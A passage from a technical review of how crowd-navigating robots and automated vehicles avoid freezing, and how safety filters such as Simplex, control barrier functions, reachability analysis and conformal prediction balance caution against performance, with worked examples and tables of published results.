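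Their method, interacting Gaussian processes, begins with a separate prediction for each walker, including the robot. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole paths, so it can represent a person who will probably walk straight on but might curve to the left. The method then multiplies these distributions by a factor for every pair of walkers at every time step:

1 − α exp(−d²/2h²)

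Here d is the distance between two walkers, h sets the safety margin, and α sets how strongly walkers avoid each other. In Trautman's experiments, α was between 0.9 and 0.99. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the two walkers would be in the same spot, 0.40 if they are h apart, and 0.99 at three times that distance. A combination of paths that keeps two people h apart for five steps is therefore about a hundredth as likely as it would be without the factor.

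The planner draws a random path for each walker, weights the combination by these factors, and repeats this many times. It then looks for the most probable combination, and the robot takes the first step of its own path in that combination. When new measurements arrive, the process starts again. With the five friends, combinations in which everyone walks straight on score almost zero. If two of the friends drift half a metre apart, each of their paths is slightly less likely on its own, but the combination scores well because the robot can pass through the gap that would open between them.

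Some people won't make way, perhaps because they haven't seen the robot. The planner initially predicts that they will, but as the robot gets closer and they keep walking, the measurements outweigh that prediction and the planner finds a way around them. This safeguard takes time to work, so it presumably suits a slow robot better than a fast one.

Trautman first tested the method on video of crowds outside a university building in Zurich. In ten runs, the planner had the same start and destination as a real pedestrian. The joint planner's paths averaged 370 pixels, against 378 for the pedestrians and 403 for a planner that predicted each person separately. The second planner's longer paths added little safety, since the two planners' median closest distances to anyone were 21.5 and 22.5 pixels. But the people in a recording can't react to a robot. The real pedestrian had opened the gaps,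 so the test shows that the planner could anticipate them but doesn't show whether a robot could get people to open them.

### Trials in a university cafeteria

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013) sent a robot through lunchtime crowds at the California Institute of Technology. It had to travel six metres between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. Overhead cameras tracked the customers, and the planner received the positions of the five most likely to collide with the robot. People in the crowd could barely see the first version, so the team built it up to the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat.

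The researchers completed 488 runs in about three months. They counted a run as unsafe if the operator had to stop the robot, for instance because it was within a metre of somebody and neither was managing to avoid the other. The version with several destinations also took into account the various food counters a customer might be heading for.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Estimated unsafe share in equally dense crowds |
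|---|---|---|---|
| Each person predicted separately | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Joint prediction | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Joint prediction, several destinations | 108 | 19% | 32% |

Joint prediction with several destinations was an estimated two times as safe as separate prediction after adjusting for crowd density, which is still a large improvement. The raw difference was more than threefold, but more of the joint planners' runs took place when the cafeteria was quiet. To correct for this, the last column applies each planner's unsafe rate at each density to the mix of densities that the separate planner met. The adjusted estimate relies on very few runs in the densest crowds, where every planner usually failed.

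The separate planner was unsafe because it was too cautious. It made the robot creep along the walls to avoid the crowd, but the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to keep from hitting them. A fourth planner only drove straight ahead, at up to 0.3 m/s, and slowed or stopped for anyone in the way. It was always safe, but above 0.55 people per square metre it stopped and waited for the crowd to thin. People steering the robot by remote control did better than every planner, though they too found densities above 0.8 people per square metre extremely difficult.

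An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot throughout, which probably affected how customers behaved. The team tried to keep this the same for every planner, so it casts more doubt on the absolute rates than on the comparison between planners.

### Later methods

Some robots avoid freezing without relying on people to make room. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that identifies the pedestrians whose movement would bring them closer to it, predicts their positions a short time ahead, and draws the smallest convex area containing those positions. If the robot is about to enter this area, it turns by the smallest angle that avoids it, or passes behind the nearest person, early enough that it does not need to escape later.

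In simulations where one pedestrian walked up to the robot from three metres away and stopped in front of it, Frozone never froze and three other methods always did. Its results with more people were less decisive. In a corridor with 15 pedestrians, it reached its goal without a collision in 60% of attempts, compared with 10% to 40% for the others. With five people moving at random, it succeeded in 60% of attempts, and one other method succeeded in 70%. Above one person per square metre, Frozone hands control to a learned planner, and Sathyamoorthy and colleagues concede that they can't rule out freezing unless people cooperate.

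A planner that learns by trial and error in simulation may pick up some cooperation without an explicit model of it. In *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), Fan, Cheng and colleagues tested such a planner in a simulated corridor, supermarket and airport. They counted a robot as frozen if its forward speed stayed below a threshold for a set period.

| Planner | Frozen | Lost | Reached the goal |
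|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 65–84% | 16–32% | 0–3% |
| Learned | 5–17% | 63–86% | 4–24% |
| Learned, with recovery when lost | 3–28% | 10–36% | 61–68% |

Learning almost stopped the robots from freezing, but most of them then got lost because the crowd hid the landmarks they used to locate themselves. Most reached their destinations only after the team added a way to recover. A low freezing rate is therefore weak evidence that a robot is useful.

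A robot that avoids getting stuck isn't necessarily safe. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, note that heavy penalties for collisions during training can teach a robot to freeze. Their planner uses a milder penalty for coming too close to people, which shrinks as the crowd gets denser. They trained it with 11 to 16 pedestrians in a space three metres square and tested it with up to 21. It reached its goal in more than 99% of runs, but only 86% were free of collisions, so in at least 13% of runs it hit somebody and still arrived. ORCA, an older method that calculates collision-free velocities, stayed very safe in the same tests but often froze. Compared with ORCA, the new planner seems to have traded some safety for less freezing, but its lead of more than 60 percentage points in collision-free runs over other learned planners looks like real progress.

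*Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) reports a clearer gain. Its planner succeeded in 95% of long simulated trips, compared with 75% for the best earlier method tested, and took about the same time. The robot also drove through a gym, a subway station and a shopping mall.

*HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that falls in behind people going its way, as pedestrians do in crowds. In training, the robot earned a reward for matching the speed and direction of a nearby group. Its collision-avoidance software still predicts each person's path separately, as a straight line, but a robot moving with a group meets fewer people head-on. In simulation it froze less than the alternatives, and it worked without retraining in a museum and at Expo 2025 in Osaka. The method would presumably help less where nobody is going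 the robot's way.

Freezing rates from different studies are hard to compare because they measure freezing differently. Zhu and colleagues measure the share of time at zero speed, Sathyamoorthy and colleagues count attempts in which the robot was stuck or oscillating for more than ten seconds, and *TASC* (2026) counts trips that run out of time, which it calls the standard proxy. Most of the figures also come from simulations, where programmers decide how readily people make room. Trautman and Patel suggest using simulation mainly to rule methods out.

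None of these methods helps much when a robot is surrounded by people who are standing still and talking. In *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot*, Cruz-Maya (2020) considered a noisy party, where guests might not hear a robot ask them to move, and proposed that Pepper, a small humanoid robot, reach out and touch the hand of the person in its way.

### Merging and turning as games

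Drivers also make room. Suppose a car needs 30 metres to merge and the gap beside it is only 20 metres long. If its planner predicts the driver at the back of the gap will hold a steady speed, the car has to wait, and in heavy traffic the next gap may be no better. But drivers often slow down when a car signals and starts to move over. If this driver slows gently, at 1 m/s², the gap reaches 30 metres in about four and a half seconds.

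Game theory deals with choices like this, where each side's best move depends on what the other does. A game-based planner works out the other driver's best reply to each path the car could take, then chooses the path with the best outcome for the car. Sadigh and colleagues built such a planner in *Planning for Cars that Coordinate with People* (2018), using a model of drivers' preferences learned from examples of human driving. In a simulator, the car merged in front of people because the planner predicted they would brake. At a junction, it backed up slightly, which encouraged the other driver to go first. It could also make a small move to test whether a driver was paying attention.

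A planner that assumes the other driver will notice the car and respond sensibly runs the same risk that Trautman and Krause saw in robots that expect a crowd to part. The driver may be looking at a phone or may refuse to yield. How much this matters depends on whether the car can still back out. Say a successful merge saves ten seconds and an abandoned one loses three. The attempt is then worthwhile if the driver yields more than 23% of the time. If the car can't back out, and a refusal leads to a collision that we count as 1,000 seconds of delay, the driver must yield more than 99% of the time. A real injury would count for far more. Contingency planning preserves the car's ability to back out by keeping an escape path open until the other driver's intention is clear.

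The RSS merging rule relies on the other driver's brakes and reaction time, but not on their willingness to help. A planner could use a game-theoretic model to choose among the moves that RSS permits. It would gain less space than a bolder planner, but a driver who was slow to make room would delay it rather than cause a crash.

### When people know the car will stop

People can also plan around how a car will react. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) treats a pedestrian crossing as a game of chicken. Pedestrians often wait even where they have priority, because a driver might be distracted, drunk or unwilling to stop. In the simplest version of the game, a pedestrian steps out if the time saved is worth more than the chance that the car won't stop multiplied by the harm it would do. If the car always yields, that chance is zero, so stepping out is worthwhile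 however little time it saves.

Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians could behave with impunity around cautious autonomous cars. This could make city neighbourhoods friendlier to people on foot, but it would also slow the cars and might discourage people from using them. If pedestrians arrive at random, one every two seconds on average, and a car needs a five-second gap between them, the formula for waiting at a junction gives an average wait of 17 seconds. With one pedestrian a second, the average wait is more than two minutes.

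There is little direct evidence that people take advantage of machines that yield. In the cafeteria trials, one customer worked out that the robot was turning on the spot to look for a clear path, and kept stepping in front of it. The researchers called this the "robot dance". It shows that people will test a machine that yields, but the motive was apparently amusement rather than saving time. *Ghost Driver*, a 2016 Stanford field study, hid a driver inside a car-seat costume and found that pedestrians mostly treated the seemingly driverless car like any other. Those pedestrians had no reason to think that the car would always stop, though, and people who meet such cars every day may learn that it will. The game also assumes that the car always detects pedestrians, but a pedestrian who doubts its sensors still has a reason to wait.

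### Stopping for things that will never move

Fixed caution rules can also leave a car stuck when no people are around. In *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), Wan and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, tested three versions of the planning software from the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware and found nine previously unknown faults. Harmless roadside objects could make a car stop permanently on an empty road or give up a lane change it could have made safely.

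The trouble lay in the planner's rules, since the objects the car detected were real but didn't block its way. Wan told Tech Briefs' *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that planners are deliberately designed with an abundance of caution, but that too much of it can lead to "a car becoming a traffic obstruction, or worse". It is reasonable for a car to wait for a pedestrian, who will eventually move on, but a car that waits for a cardboard box to move may need a person's help.

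Shrinking the safety margin for everything would prevent some of these stops, but it would also leave less room for a child who steps off the kerb. A planner does better if it treats people and objects differently. In a separate simulation by Febbraro and colleagues, a robot spent 22.84% of the time inside somebody's personal space when it handled pedestrians as ordinary obstacles, and 2.11% when it recognised them as people.

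## How does a safety filter limit its own interference?

The simple supervisor that Hasuo favours for enforcing RSS is a safety filter. A capable controller that has not been proven safe drives the vehicle, and the filter checks each action the controller proposes, changing the action only if safety would otherwise be lost. How much performance is lost depends on how often and how abruptly the filter overrides the controller.

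### The Simplex architecture

This division of labour predates driverless taxis. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the Simplex architecture to about 20 years earlier. Simplex has an advanced controller that performs well, a baseline controller simple enough to verify, and a decision module that switches between them. Only the baseline controller and the decision module need certification. Developers can therefore upgrade the advanced controller without weakening the safety argument, which suits software that changes often. *S3A* (2012) describes the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists early uses in pacemakers, avionics and a fleet of remote-controlled cars. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the supervised component may be a neural network or even a human pilot.

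The decision module must determine whether there is still time to switch to the baseline controller. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the baseline controller could take over there and keep the system safe from then on, allowing for the system's momentum. Because the module checks only at intervals, a common rule is to shrink the set of recoverable states by the farthest the system could move between checks. A car travelling at 15 m/s with ten checks a second would need an extra 1.5 metres of margin.

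The module can hand control back once the danger has passed, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes for path-following robots. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) points out that the original Simplex design makes it hard to choose a switching point that balances safety and performance, and that the change of controller can be sudden.

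### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function makes the intervention gradual. It is a function h of the machine's state that is non-negative throughout a chosen safe set. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −k h

where k is a positive number that the developer chooses. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall shrinks, and at zero it may not fall at all, so the machine can't leave the safe set. This works only if the machine always has some action within its physical limits that meets the condition.

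The filter picks the permitted action closest to the one the controller proposed. For many vehicle models, finding that action is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve at every control step. *DualShield* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites an early application to adaptive cruise control.

Consider a car travelling at speed v towards a stopped obstacle at distance d. It can brake at up to 6 m/s², so it needs v²/12 metres to stop. The function h = d − v²/12 is the distance that would remain after a full stop. If the car accelerates at a, the distance to the obstacle shrinks by v metres a second and the stopping distance grows by va/6, which gives dh/dt = −v − va/6. The condition then becomes

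a ≤ 6(kh/v − 1)

At 50 metres and 15 m/s, the stopping distance is 18.75 metres, so h is 31.25 metres. With k = 0.5, the car may still accelerate at up to 0.25 m/s², but with k = 0.2 it must already brake at 3.5 m/s² or more. The safety proof is the same for both values.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Developers usually have to find h themselves, and the set they can verify may be smaller than necessary. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the largest set of states from which a controller can keep the machine safe against the worst disturbance within stated limits. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, write the calculation for a machine that acts in steps as

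V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

Here x is the current state, and g is the current margin to failure, such as the distance to an obstacle. The controller picks an action u, the disturbance d takes the most harmful value for that action, and f gives the next state. V is therefore the smallest margin that will ever occur under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbance. States where V is at least zero make up the largest safe set. Letting the disturbance depend on the controller's action makes the calculation somewhat cautious, since a real gust of wind doesn't change in response to how a drone steers.

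A filter based on this calculation can pass the controller's actions through unchanged until the next one might take the machine out of the set, and then apply the safest available action instead. For the braking car, the largest safe set contains every state in which d is at least v²/12, so the filter lets the car continue at 15 m/s until it is 18.75 metres from the obstacle, then brakes fully.

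### Early and gentle, or late and hard

The barrier function h = d − v²/12 describes the same safe set as the reachability calculation, so the two filters differ only in how they treat states inside that set. If the controller's proposed speed stays at 15 m/s, the barrier filter starts to brake at a distance of v²/12 + v/k. The last column below assumes that the obstacle moves away just as a car with the edge-only filter would reach 18.75 metres, and gives the car's speed at that moment.

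| Filter | Distance at which braking starts | Hardest braking | Speed if the obstacle then clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.2 | 93.75 m | 1.9 m/s² | 7.9 m/s |
| k = 0.5 | 48.75 m | 3.5 m/s² | 11.2 m/s |
| k = 1 | 33.75 m | 4.9 m/s² | 13.0 m/s |
| Edge-only | 18.75 m | 6.0 m/s² | 15.0 m/s |

If the obstacle stays where it is, gentle braking delays the car only slightly. The edge-only car stops about 4.6 seconds after passing the 50-metre mark. By then the car with k = 0.5 is about four metres from the obstacle and moving at 3 m/s. Early braking loses more time when the obstacle would have moved away anyway, because the car has slowed unnecessarily and must speed up again.

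In return, the gentle filter keeps some braking in reserve. If a damp road limits braking to 4 m/s², the edge-only car hits the obstacle at 8.7 m/s (31 km/h). The car with k = 0.5 never needs more than 3.5 m/s², so it still stops in time. An edge-only filter is the least restrictive choice if the model is exact, but it leaves no margin for errors in the model.

Even with a perfect model, the filter can brake too late because it checks the distance only every tenth of a second. If the car is just outside the 18.75-metre limit at one check, it is almost 1.5 metres inside it at the next. Even with full braking, it then hits the obstacle at about 15 km/h.

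Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, measured this effect with a simulated robot that drove at 0.3 m/s past four round obstacles. Its controller ignored the obstacles, so avoiding them was left entirely to the filter. With 0.1 to 0.4 seconds between control updates, the edge-only filter prevented collisions in just 5 to 11% of runs. Most collisions were shallow, with the robot's outline overlapping an obstacle by a median of 16 to 46 millimetres.

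Borquez then enlarged the unsafe set to include every state from which the robot could enter it before the next update if the controller and the disturbance both pushed it that way. This raised the number of safe runs to between 67 and 86. Borquez gives a proof that the enlarged set keeps the robot safe, but acknowledges that the remaining failures rule out a guarantee. The original set is based on the assumption that the robot can adjust its steering continuously, and enlarging the set corrects only for the late start of the intervention. Safety improved as updates became less frequent, probably because the worst-case assumption then added more margin than the robot needed.

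Developers can combine the two approaches by using the value V from the reachability calculation as the barrier function. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) reports a test of such a filter in a real car with a human driver. On the straights, the filter mostly followed the driver's steering and throttle. When the car entered turns too fast, the filter cut the requested torque by more than 1,200 newton-metres, and in one turn that the driver misjudged, it kept the car on the track.

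### Safe sets that are too small

A filter that intervenes only at the edge of its safe set can still be too cautious if the set is too small. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that the usual ways of constructing a barrier function often produce a very small safe set. An engineer might be able to prove that the braking car is safe only when it is standing still at least one metre from the obstacle. A filter that kept the car within that set would never let it move.

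A backup controller can expand the set. At each step, the filter simulates the backup taking over now. If the simulated car reaches the small set without a collision, the present state is safe too. With full braking as the backup, a car travelling at 15 m/s with 50 metres of room stops after 2.5 seconds with 31.25 metres to spare, so it passes the test.

How far the set expands depends on the backup. At 15 m/s, a car needs 19.75 metres to stop with a metre to spare under full braking, but 38.5 metres if the backup brakes at only 3 m/s². The set also depends on how far ahead the filter simulates. After two seconds of full braking, the car is still moving at 3 m/s, so a filter that simulates only two seconds ahead would reject 15 m/s at any distance.

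Several papers address these limits. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) computes the small set and the backup controller together to obtain a larger safe set, and *SafeSpace* (2026) combines the sets from backup controllers. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) uses parts of backup trajectories to enlarge the set in which a simulation may end. In the two-second example, the car moving at 3 m/s would pass if the filter already had a safe stop from that state in memory. If the model of the car's brakes is right, these methods can reduce interference without accepting more risk, and so move the frontier.

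### Disturbance bounds that are too wide

The safe set also shrinks when the developer allows for larger disturbances. If the braking car must be ready for a road that halves its braking to 3 m/s², the edge of the safe set moves from 18.75 metres to 37.5, and on a dry road the added distance is unnecessary caution.

Learned filters are often trained for a fixed bound on disturbances such as wind. In *From Space to Time*, Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025) show why this is a problem for drones flying among tall buildings. A filter trained for the city's strongest gusts is too cautious in calm streets, but training it for calmer air makes it unsafe in the gusts. Switching between filters according to the present wind doesn't solve this, because each one is safe only while the wind stays within its bound, and the drone may be about to fly round a windy corner. Tonkens and colleagues instead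 adjust the filter in flight, using measurements of the wind and how fast it is changing.

*LBA-CBF* (2026) points out that more data can't make a fixed bound less conservative. A filter that estimates conditions as it goes can be less cautious, but its estimates take time to adjust after a sudden change in tyre grip, which is when the car most needs the filter.

How a filter bounds the disturbance also affects how much it interferes. A standard reachability calculation limits the disturbance at each instant, so it must allow for the largest disturbance lasting indefinitely. *LEAP-CBF* (2026) instead limits the total disturbance over time. It reports that where a limit on the total would describe the danger better, a standard filter behaves conservatively and intervenes more strongly.

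Suppose the braking car could meet an icy patch that halves its braking for at most one second. The worst moment to meet the ice is at the start, when the car is fastest. The car covers 13.5 metres during that second and slows to 12 m/s, then needs another 12 metres to stop. It therefore needs 25.5 metres in total, compared with 37.5 metres if the ice could halve its braking for the whole stop.

### The cost of an exact calculation

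Reachability analysis avoids undersized sets in principle, but the standard method stores a value for every point on a grid of possible states. Each new variable multiplies the number of points. Yang and colleagues described two cars with five variables: their relative position in two directions, the angle between them and each car's speed. Their grid had about 41 million points, and the calculation took about three hours on a workstation.

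Adding a third car at the same resolution would require four more variables and make the grid 5.12 million times as large. If the time grew in proportion, the calculation would take about 1,750 years. Yang and colleagues avoid this by treating each pair of vehicles separately and checking every pair at each step. But an action that is safe for one pair may be unsafe for another, and sometimes no action satisfies every check. Their filter then violates the safety condition by as little as possible, so that it can always return an action.

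### Learning the value function

A neural network can estimate V without a grid. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Oh and colleagues use three networks. The first estimates the safety value of each combination of state, action and disturbance, the second learns to choose actions that raise this value, and the third learns disturbances that lower it. The third network receives each action before choosing a disturbance and learns faster than the second, so the second trains against disturbances close to the worst case. The method needs only a simulator or a machine to experiment with, not the equations of motion.

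They also prove that the exact V is a valid barrier function for the largest safe set, so a filter that uses it can intervene gradually without giving up any of that set. For a disturbed pendulum, a problem small enough to solve on a grid, the learned set nearly matched the largest safe set and was much bigger than the sets from two hand-designed functions.

The harder test was a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables, which an adversary could push anywhere on its body with up to 50 newtons. The robot stayed safe in 16% of 50 trials without a filter, 38% with a learned edge-only filter and 100% with the gradual filter. The edge-only filter also made the robot switch rapidly between walking and recovering, so the robot often made little progress. Here gradual intervention improved both safety and performance, because the learned edge was inaccurate and an edge-only filter leaves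 no margin for error.

### When keeping safe prevents success

A filter that changes each action as little as possible doesn't necessarily interfere least with the task as a whole. For example, a filter that considers only collisions may keep a racing car safely behind a slower one for the entire race.

In *Winning a Won Game*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a filter that also preserves the machine's ability to reach its goal and stay there. It uses two learned value functions, one for reaching the goal safely and one for remaining in it. They tested this filter and an avoid-only filter in 1,000 simulated model-car races each, with the same underlying controller.

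| Filter | Races without a collision | Overtakes per race | Time for two laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids collisions only | 98.2% | 1.0 | 111.4 s |
| Also preserves overtaking and staying ahead | 98.0% | 9.6 | 97.4 s |

Safety was practically the same, so most of the overtakes lost with the first filter were lost unnecessarily. Half of the added requirement would not have been enough, since a filter designed to get ahead but not to stay ahead completed only 56.8% of races without a collision.

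The difference was even larger for a four-legged robot that had to jump a 25-centimetre gap. In simulation, the robot crossed safely in 0.7% of attempts with the avoid-only filter and 86.9% with the new filter. The new filter also worked on a real robot.

### Planners that anticipate the filter

Much unnecessary intervention comes from the planner. If it doesn't account for the filter, it may keep choosing plans that the filter will override. *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) gives the example of an automated car overtaking a distracted driver. The planner predicts a smooth pass, but the other car drifts over and the filter makes an emergency manoeuvre. Nobody is hurt, but the passengers get a rough ride and the car loses time.

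SHARP includes the filter in the planner's predictions. The planner estimates what the other driver intends, updates that estimate as the driver moves, and simulates a few possible futures. In each one, it checks whether the filter would intervene and, if so, adds a penalty for the intervention to the plan's total. If slowing early loses two seconds and an emergency stop by the filter is as bad as losing 20, the planner should slow early when the chance of triggering the filter is above 10%, and otherwise keep going.

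Hu and colleagues tested two versions of SHARP in simulated overtaking and at a junction, each with 50 recorded human trajectories from Waymo's public dataset. They also ran 50 overtaking trials with a simulated driver who reacted to the car. On average, SHARP improved a combined performance score by at least 16% over a planner that avoided collisions but didn't anticipate the filter. All the planners had the same filter, so the improvement didn't come from weaker protection. SHARP assumes the car observes other drivers accurately, and its calculations become much harder as the number of people grows.

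*Safety with Agency* (2025) applies a related idea to human-driven racing, where the filter changes the driver's actions as little as possible. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) combines filter-aware planning with contingency plans for road users who may be hidden from view.

DualShield uses the same reachability values to guide the planner and to filter its output. The planner generates 2,000 noisy sequences of steering and acceleration, then repeatedly refines them towards ones that score better, penalizing states that would lead to a collision in the worst case. Yang and colleagues ran 100 simulated U-turns in front of drivers who might yield, ignore the car or speed up to block it.

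| Planner | Completed the turn | Collided | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualShield | 100% | 0% | 4.7 s |
| Similar planner with distance penalties only | 90% | 10% | 4.3 s |
| Different planner with a switching filter | 80% | 0% | 7.4 s |
| Conventional optimisation | 0% | 0% | — |

DualShield took 0.4 seconds longer than the planner that sometimes crashed, and 2.7 seconds less than the other planner with a filter. Some of the 2.7-second gain may come from its better search for paths rather than from anticipating the filter. DualShield isn't ready for a real car because each plan took 0.78 seconds to compute, but the simulation updated the controls every 0.1 seconds.

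A planner can also learn about the filter from experience. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training a controller behind a perfect filter does not reduce its long-run performance. Such a filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. The controller can therefore still produce any safe behaviour, so it can perform as well as the best safe controller. If overrides lower its reward, it learns to avoid them during training.

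The paper's conclusion that safety and performance do not inherently conflict applies to the filtering but not to the safety requirement itself, because the comparison is with the best safe controller and an unsafe one might still be faster. The theorem also assumes that the filter uses the exact largest safe set. In practice, it suggests that performance lost to filtering comes from a set that is too small or a controller that has not learned to work with its filter.

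### What learning gives up

With an exact value function, a non-negative V proves that a safe action exists, but a neural network's estimate of V may be positive even when a crash is already unavoidable. Oh and colleagues acknowledge in both of their 2026 papers that their guarantees don't automatically carry over to learned values. The four-legged robot had no failures in 50 trials, which is encouraging, but that result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of almost 6%.

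Developers can recover part of the guarantee by testing the finished filter. They can simulate the fallback before accepting each action, which requires a simulator that is accurate and runs faster than real time. They can also use conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a bound that holds with a stated probability. This gives a claim about how often the filter will fail rather than a proof that covers every state.

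Such a bound can greatly reduce performance if the filter lacks information. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) studied filters whose input is a neural network's compressed version of camera images and motion data. If the compression discards an obstacle, the filter receives the same input for a safe scene and a dangerous one, so it has to respond to both in the same way.

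Researchers compared two safety filters in a simulated maze with a ball and a movable block, calibrating each to accept about 2% of dangerous actions. The first filter used the planner's own compressed images and refused 30% of safe actions. The second used a separate network, trained only to recognise danger, and refused 16%. When the planner drove the ball, it reached 39% of reachable goals with the first filter and 72% with the second, the same share as with no filter. Collisions occurred in 4% of runs with the first filter, about 7% with the second and 48% with no filter.

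The calibrated average also hid a weakness in the first filter, which accepted only about 2% of all dangerous actions but 15% of those in which the block caused the danger. The bound applies to random actions like those in the test recordings, and a planner heading for a goal may propose dangerous actions more or less often.

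## Can a machine relax its worst-case assumptions and keep a guarantee?

A machine can relax its worst-case assumptions and keep a guarantee, but the guarantee usually covers less than a worst-case proof does. Methods that adjust caution to the evidence mostly guarantee a probability that a trip stays safe, or an average result over many decisions. Contingency planning is a partial exception because it still protects against every future it models. It saves time by delaying a choice until the car knows more.

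### Accepting a stated risk

A chance constraint lets a planner accept any plan whose probability of breaking a safety condition is no more than ε, a small number that the developer chooses. Zheng and colleagues apply it to a whole drive:

P(the vehicle stays safe throughout) ≥ 1 − ε

To check a plan against this, the planner needs to know how likely errors of each size are. Suppose a car predicts how far a cyclist will drift towards its lane, and the errors average zero with a standard deviation of half a metre. The extra room the car must leave depends on the error distribution that the developer assumes:

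| Assumed distribution of errors | Margin for a 5% risk | Margin for a 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.82 m | 1.55 m |
| Laplace | 0.81 m | 2.20 m |
| Any shape with that average and spread | 2.18 m | 15.8 m |

The Laplace distribution has the same standard deviation as the normal one but produces very large errors more often. At a 5% risk, the choice between them hardly matters. At 0.1%, a developer who assumed normal errors would set the margin at 1.55 metres. If the errors followed the Laplace distribution instead, the cyclist would exceed that margin 0.63% of the time, six times as often as stated. Assuming nothing about the distribution's shape avoids this mistake, but the margin is then wider than four traffic lanes. The strictest limits depend on the largest errors, which developers have recorded least often.

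It also matters whether ε applies to a whole trip or to each moment. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) warns against confusing the two, because a limit on the risk at each moment lets the chance of a safe trip fall towards zero as the trip gets longer. If a car took an independent 0.1% risk at each of ten decisions a second, it would have a 55% chance of getting through a minute safely. Real errors a tenth of a second apart are closely related, so the true figure would probably be better, but the limit on each moment doesn't guarantee that.

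### Learning the margin from past errors

Conformal prediction avoids guessing the distribution by using recorded errors directly. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, use it to set the distance a vehicle keeps from others. The basic calculation is short:

1. Run the predictor on K past cases kept out of its training, and record how far each forecast was from what happened.
2. Sort the K errors from smallest to largest.
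3. Take the error at rank (K + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up to a whole number.
4. Widen each new forecast by that error in every direction, and keep the vehicle out of the widened area.

With 99 past cases and a 5% risk, the rank is 95, so the margin is the fifth-largest error.

If a new case is no different in kind from 19 past cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The chance that it is the largest is therefore one in 20, so the largest past error is a valid 5% margin. With only 18 past cases, the required rank is 18.05, which rounds up to 19. Since there is no nineteenth error, the method returns an infinite margin. A 5% bound needs at least 19 past cases, and a 0.1% bound needs at least 999.

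A planner that looks 20 steps ahead needs more calibration cases. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that the risk over a whole trajectory is at most the sum of the risks at each step, whether or not those risks are related. Splitting a total risk of 5% equally over 20 steps allows 0.25% per step, which requires 399 cases. A total risk of 0.1% would require 19,999. Binny and Dixit need less data because they record only the largest error in each past run. Their bound then covers a whole run, though it still applies separately to each number of steps ahead.

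These are the smallest samples that give any finite margin, and the 5% is an average over all the sets of past cases a developer might have collected. A single set of 19 cases has a 38% chance of giving a true miss rate above 5%, and a 14% chance of giving one above 10%. A developer who uses the largest error as the margin would need 90 cases to be 99% sure of staying within 5%.

The result is a probability per trip that holds on average across trips similar to the recorded ones. A car could meet a 5% limit overall and still miss much more often with cyclists than with lorries.

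### When the traffic changes

The argument about the 20 places assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the old and new ones together would not change their joint probabilities. Suppose a developer records errors near a school in August. In September the children return, and they change direction more suddenly than the adults in the recordings. The new errors tend to rank near the top, and because the margin is still based on the August data, the true miss rate rises.

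The car's own behavior can also break exchangeability. Developers often collect the first forecast errors with a car that adds no safety margin. When the car later adds one, it keeps farther away and slows earlier, and other drivers respond, so the recorded errors no longer represent the traffic around it. Binny and Dixit measured this effect with simulated vehicles that crossed each other's paths. A miss means that a vehicle ended up outside the widened forecast, and a success is a run that reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

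| Vehicles and method | Misses allowed | Actual misses | Runs with a collision | Successes | Mean time of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, no margin | — | — | 43% | 57% | 6.1 s |
| Two, calibrated once | 15% | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% | 7.6 s |
| Two, recalibrated and retrained | 15% | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97% | 6.8 s |
| Three, no margin | — | — | 35% | 24.5% | 8.7 s |
| Three, calibrated once | 10% | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% | 11.0 s |
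| Three, recalibrated and retrained | 10% | 7.1% | 0% | 97% | 11.9 s |

A single calibration was far too cautious with two vehicles, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three vehicles, all using margins, vehicles fell outside their forecast areas four times as often as the stated probability allowed. Few of these misses led to collisions, since a vehicle can be outside its forecast area without being in another's way, but the stated probability was unreliable.

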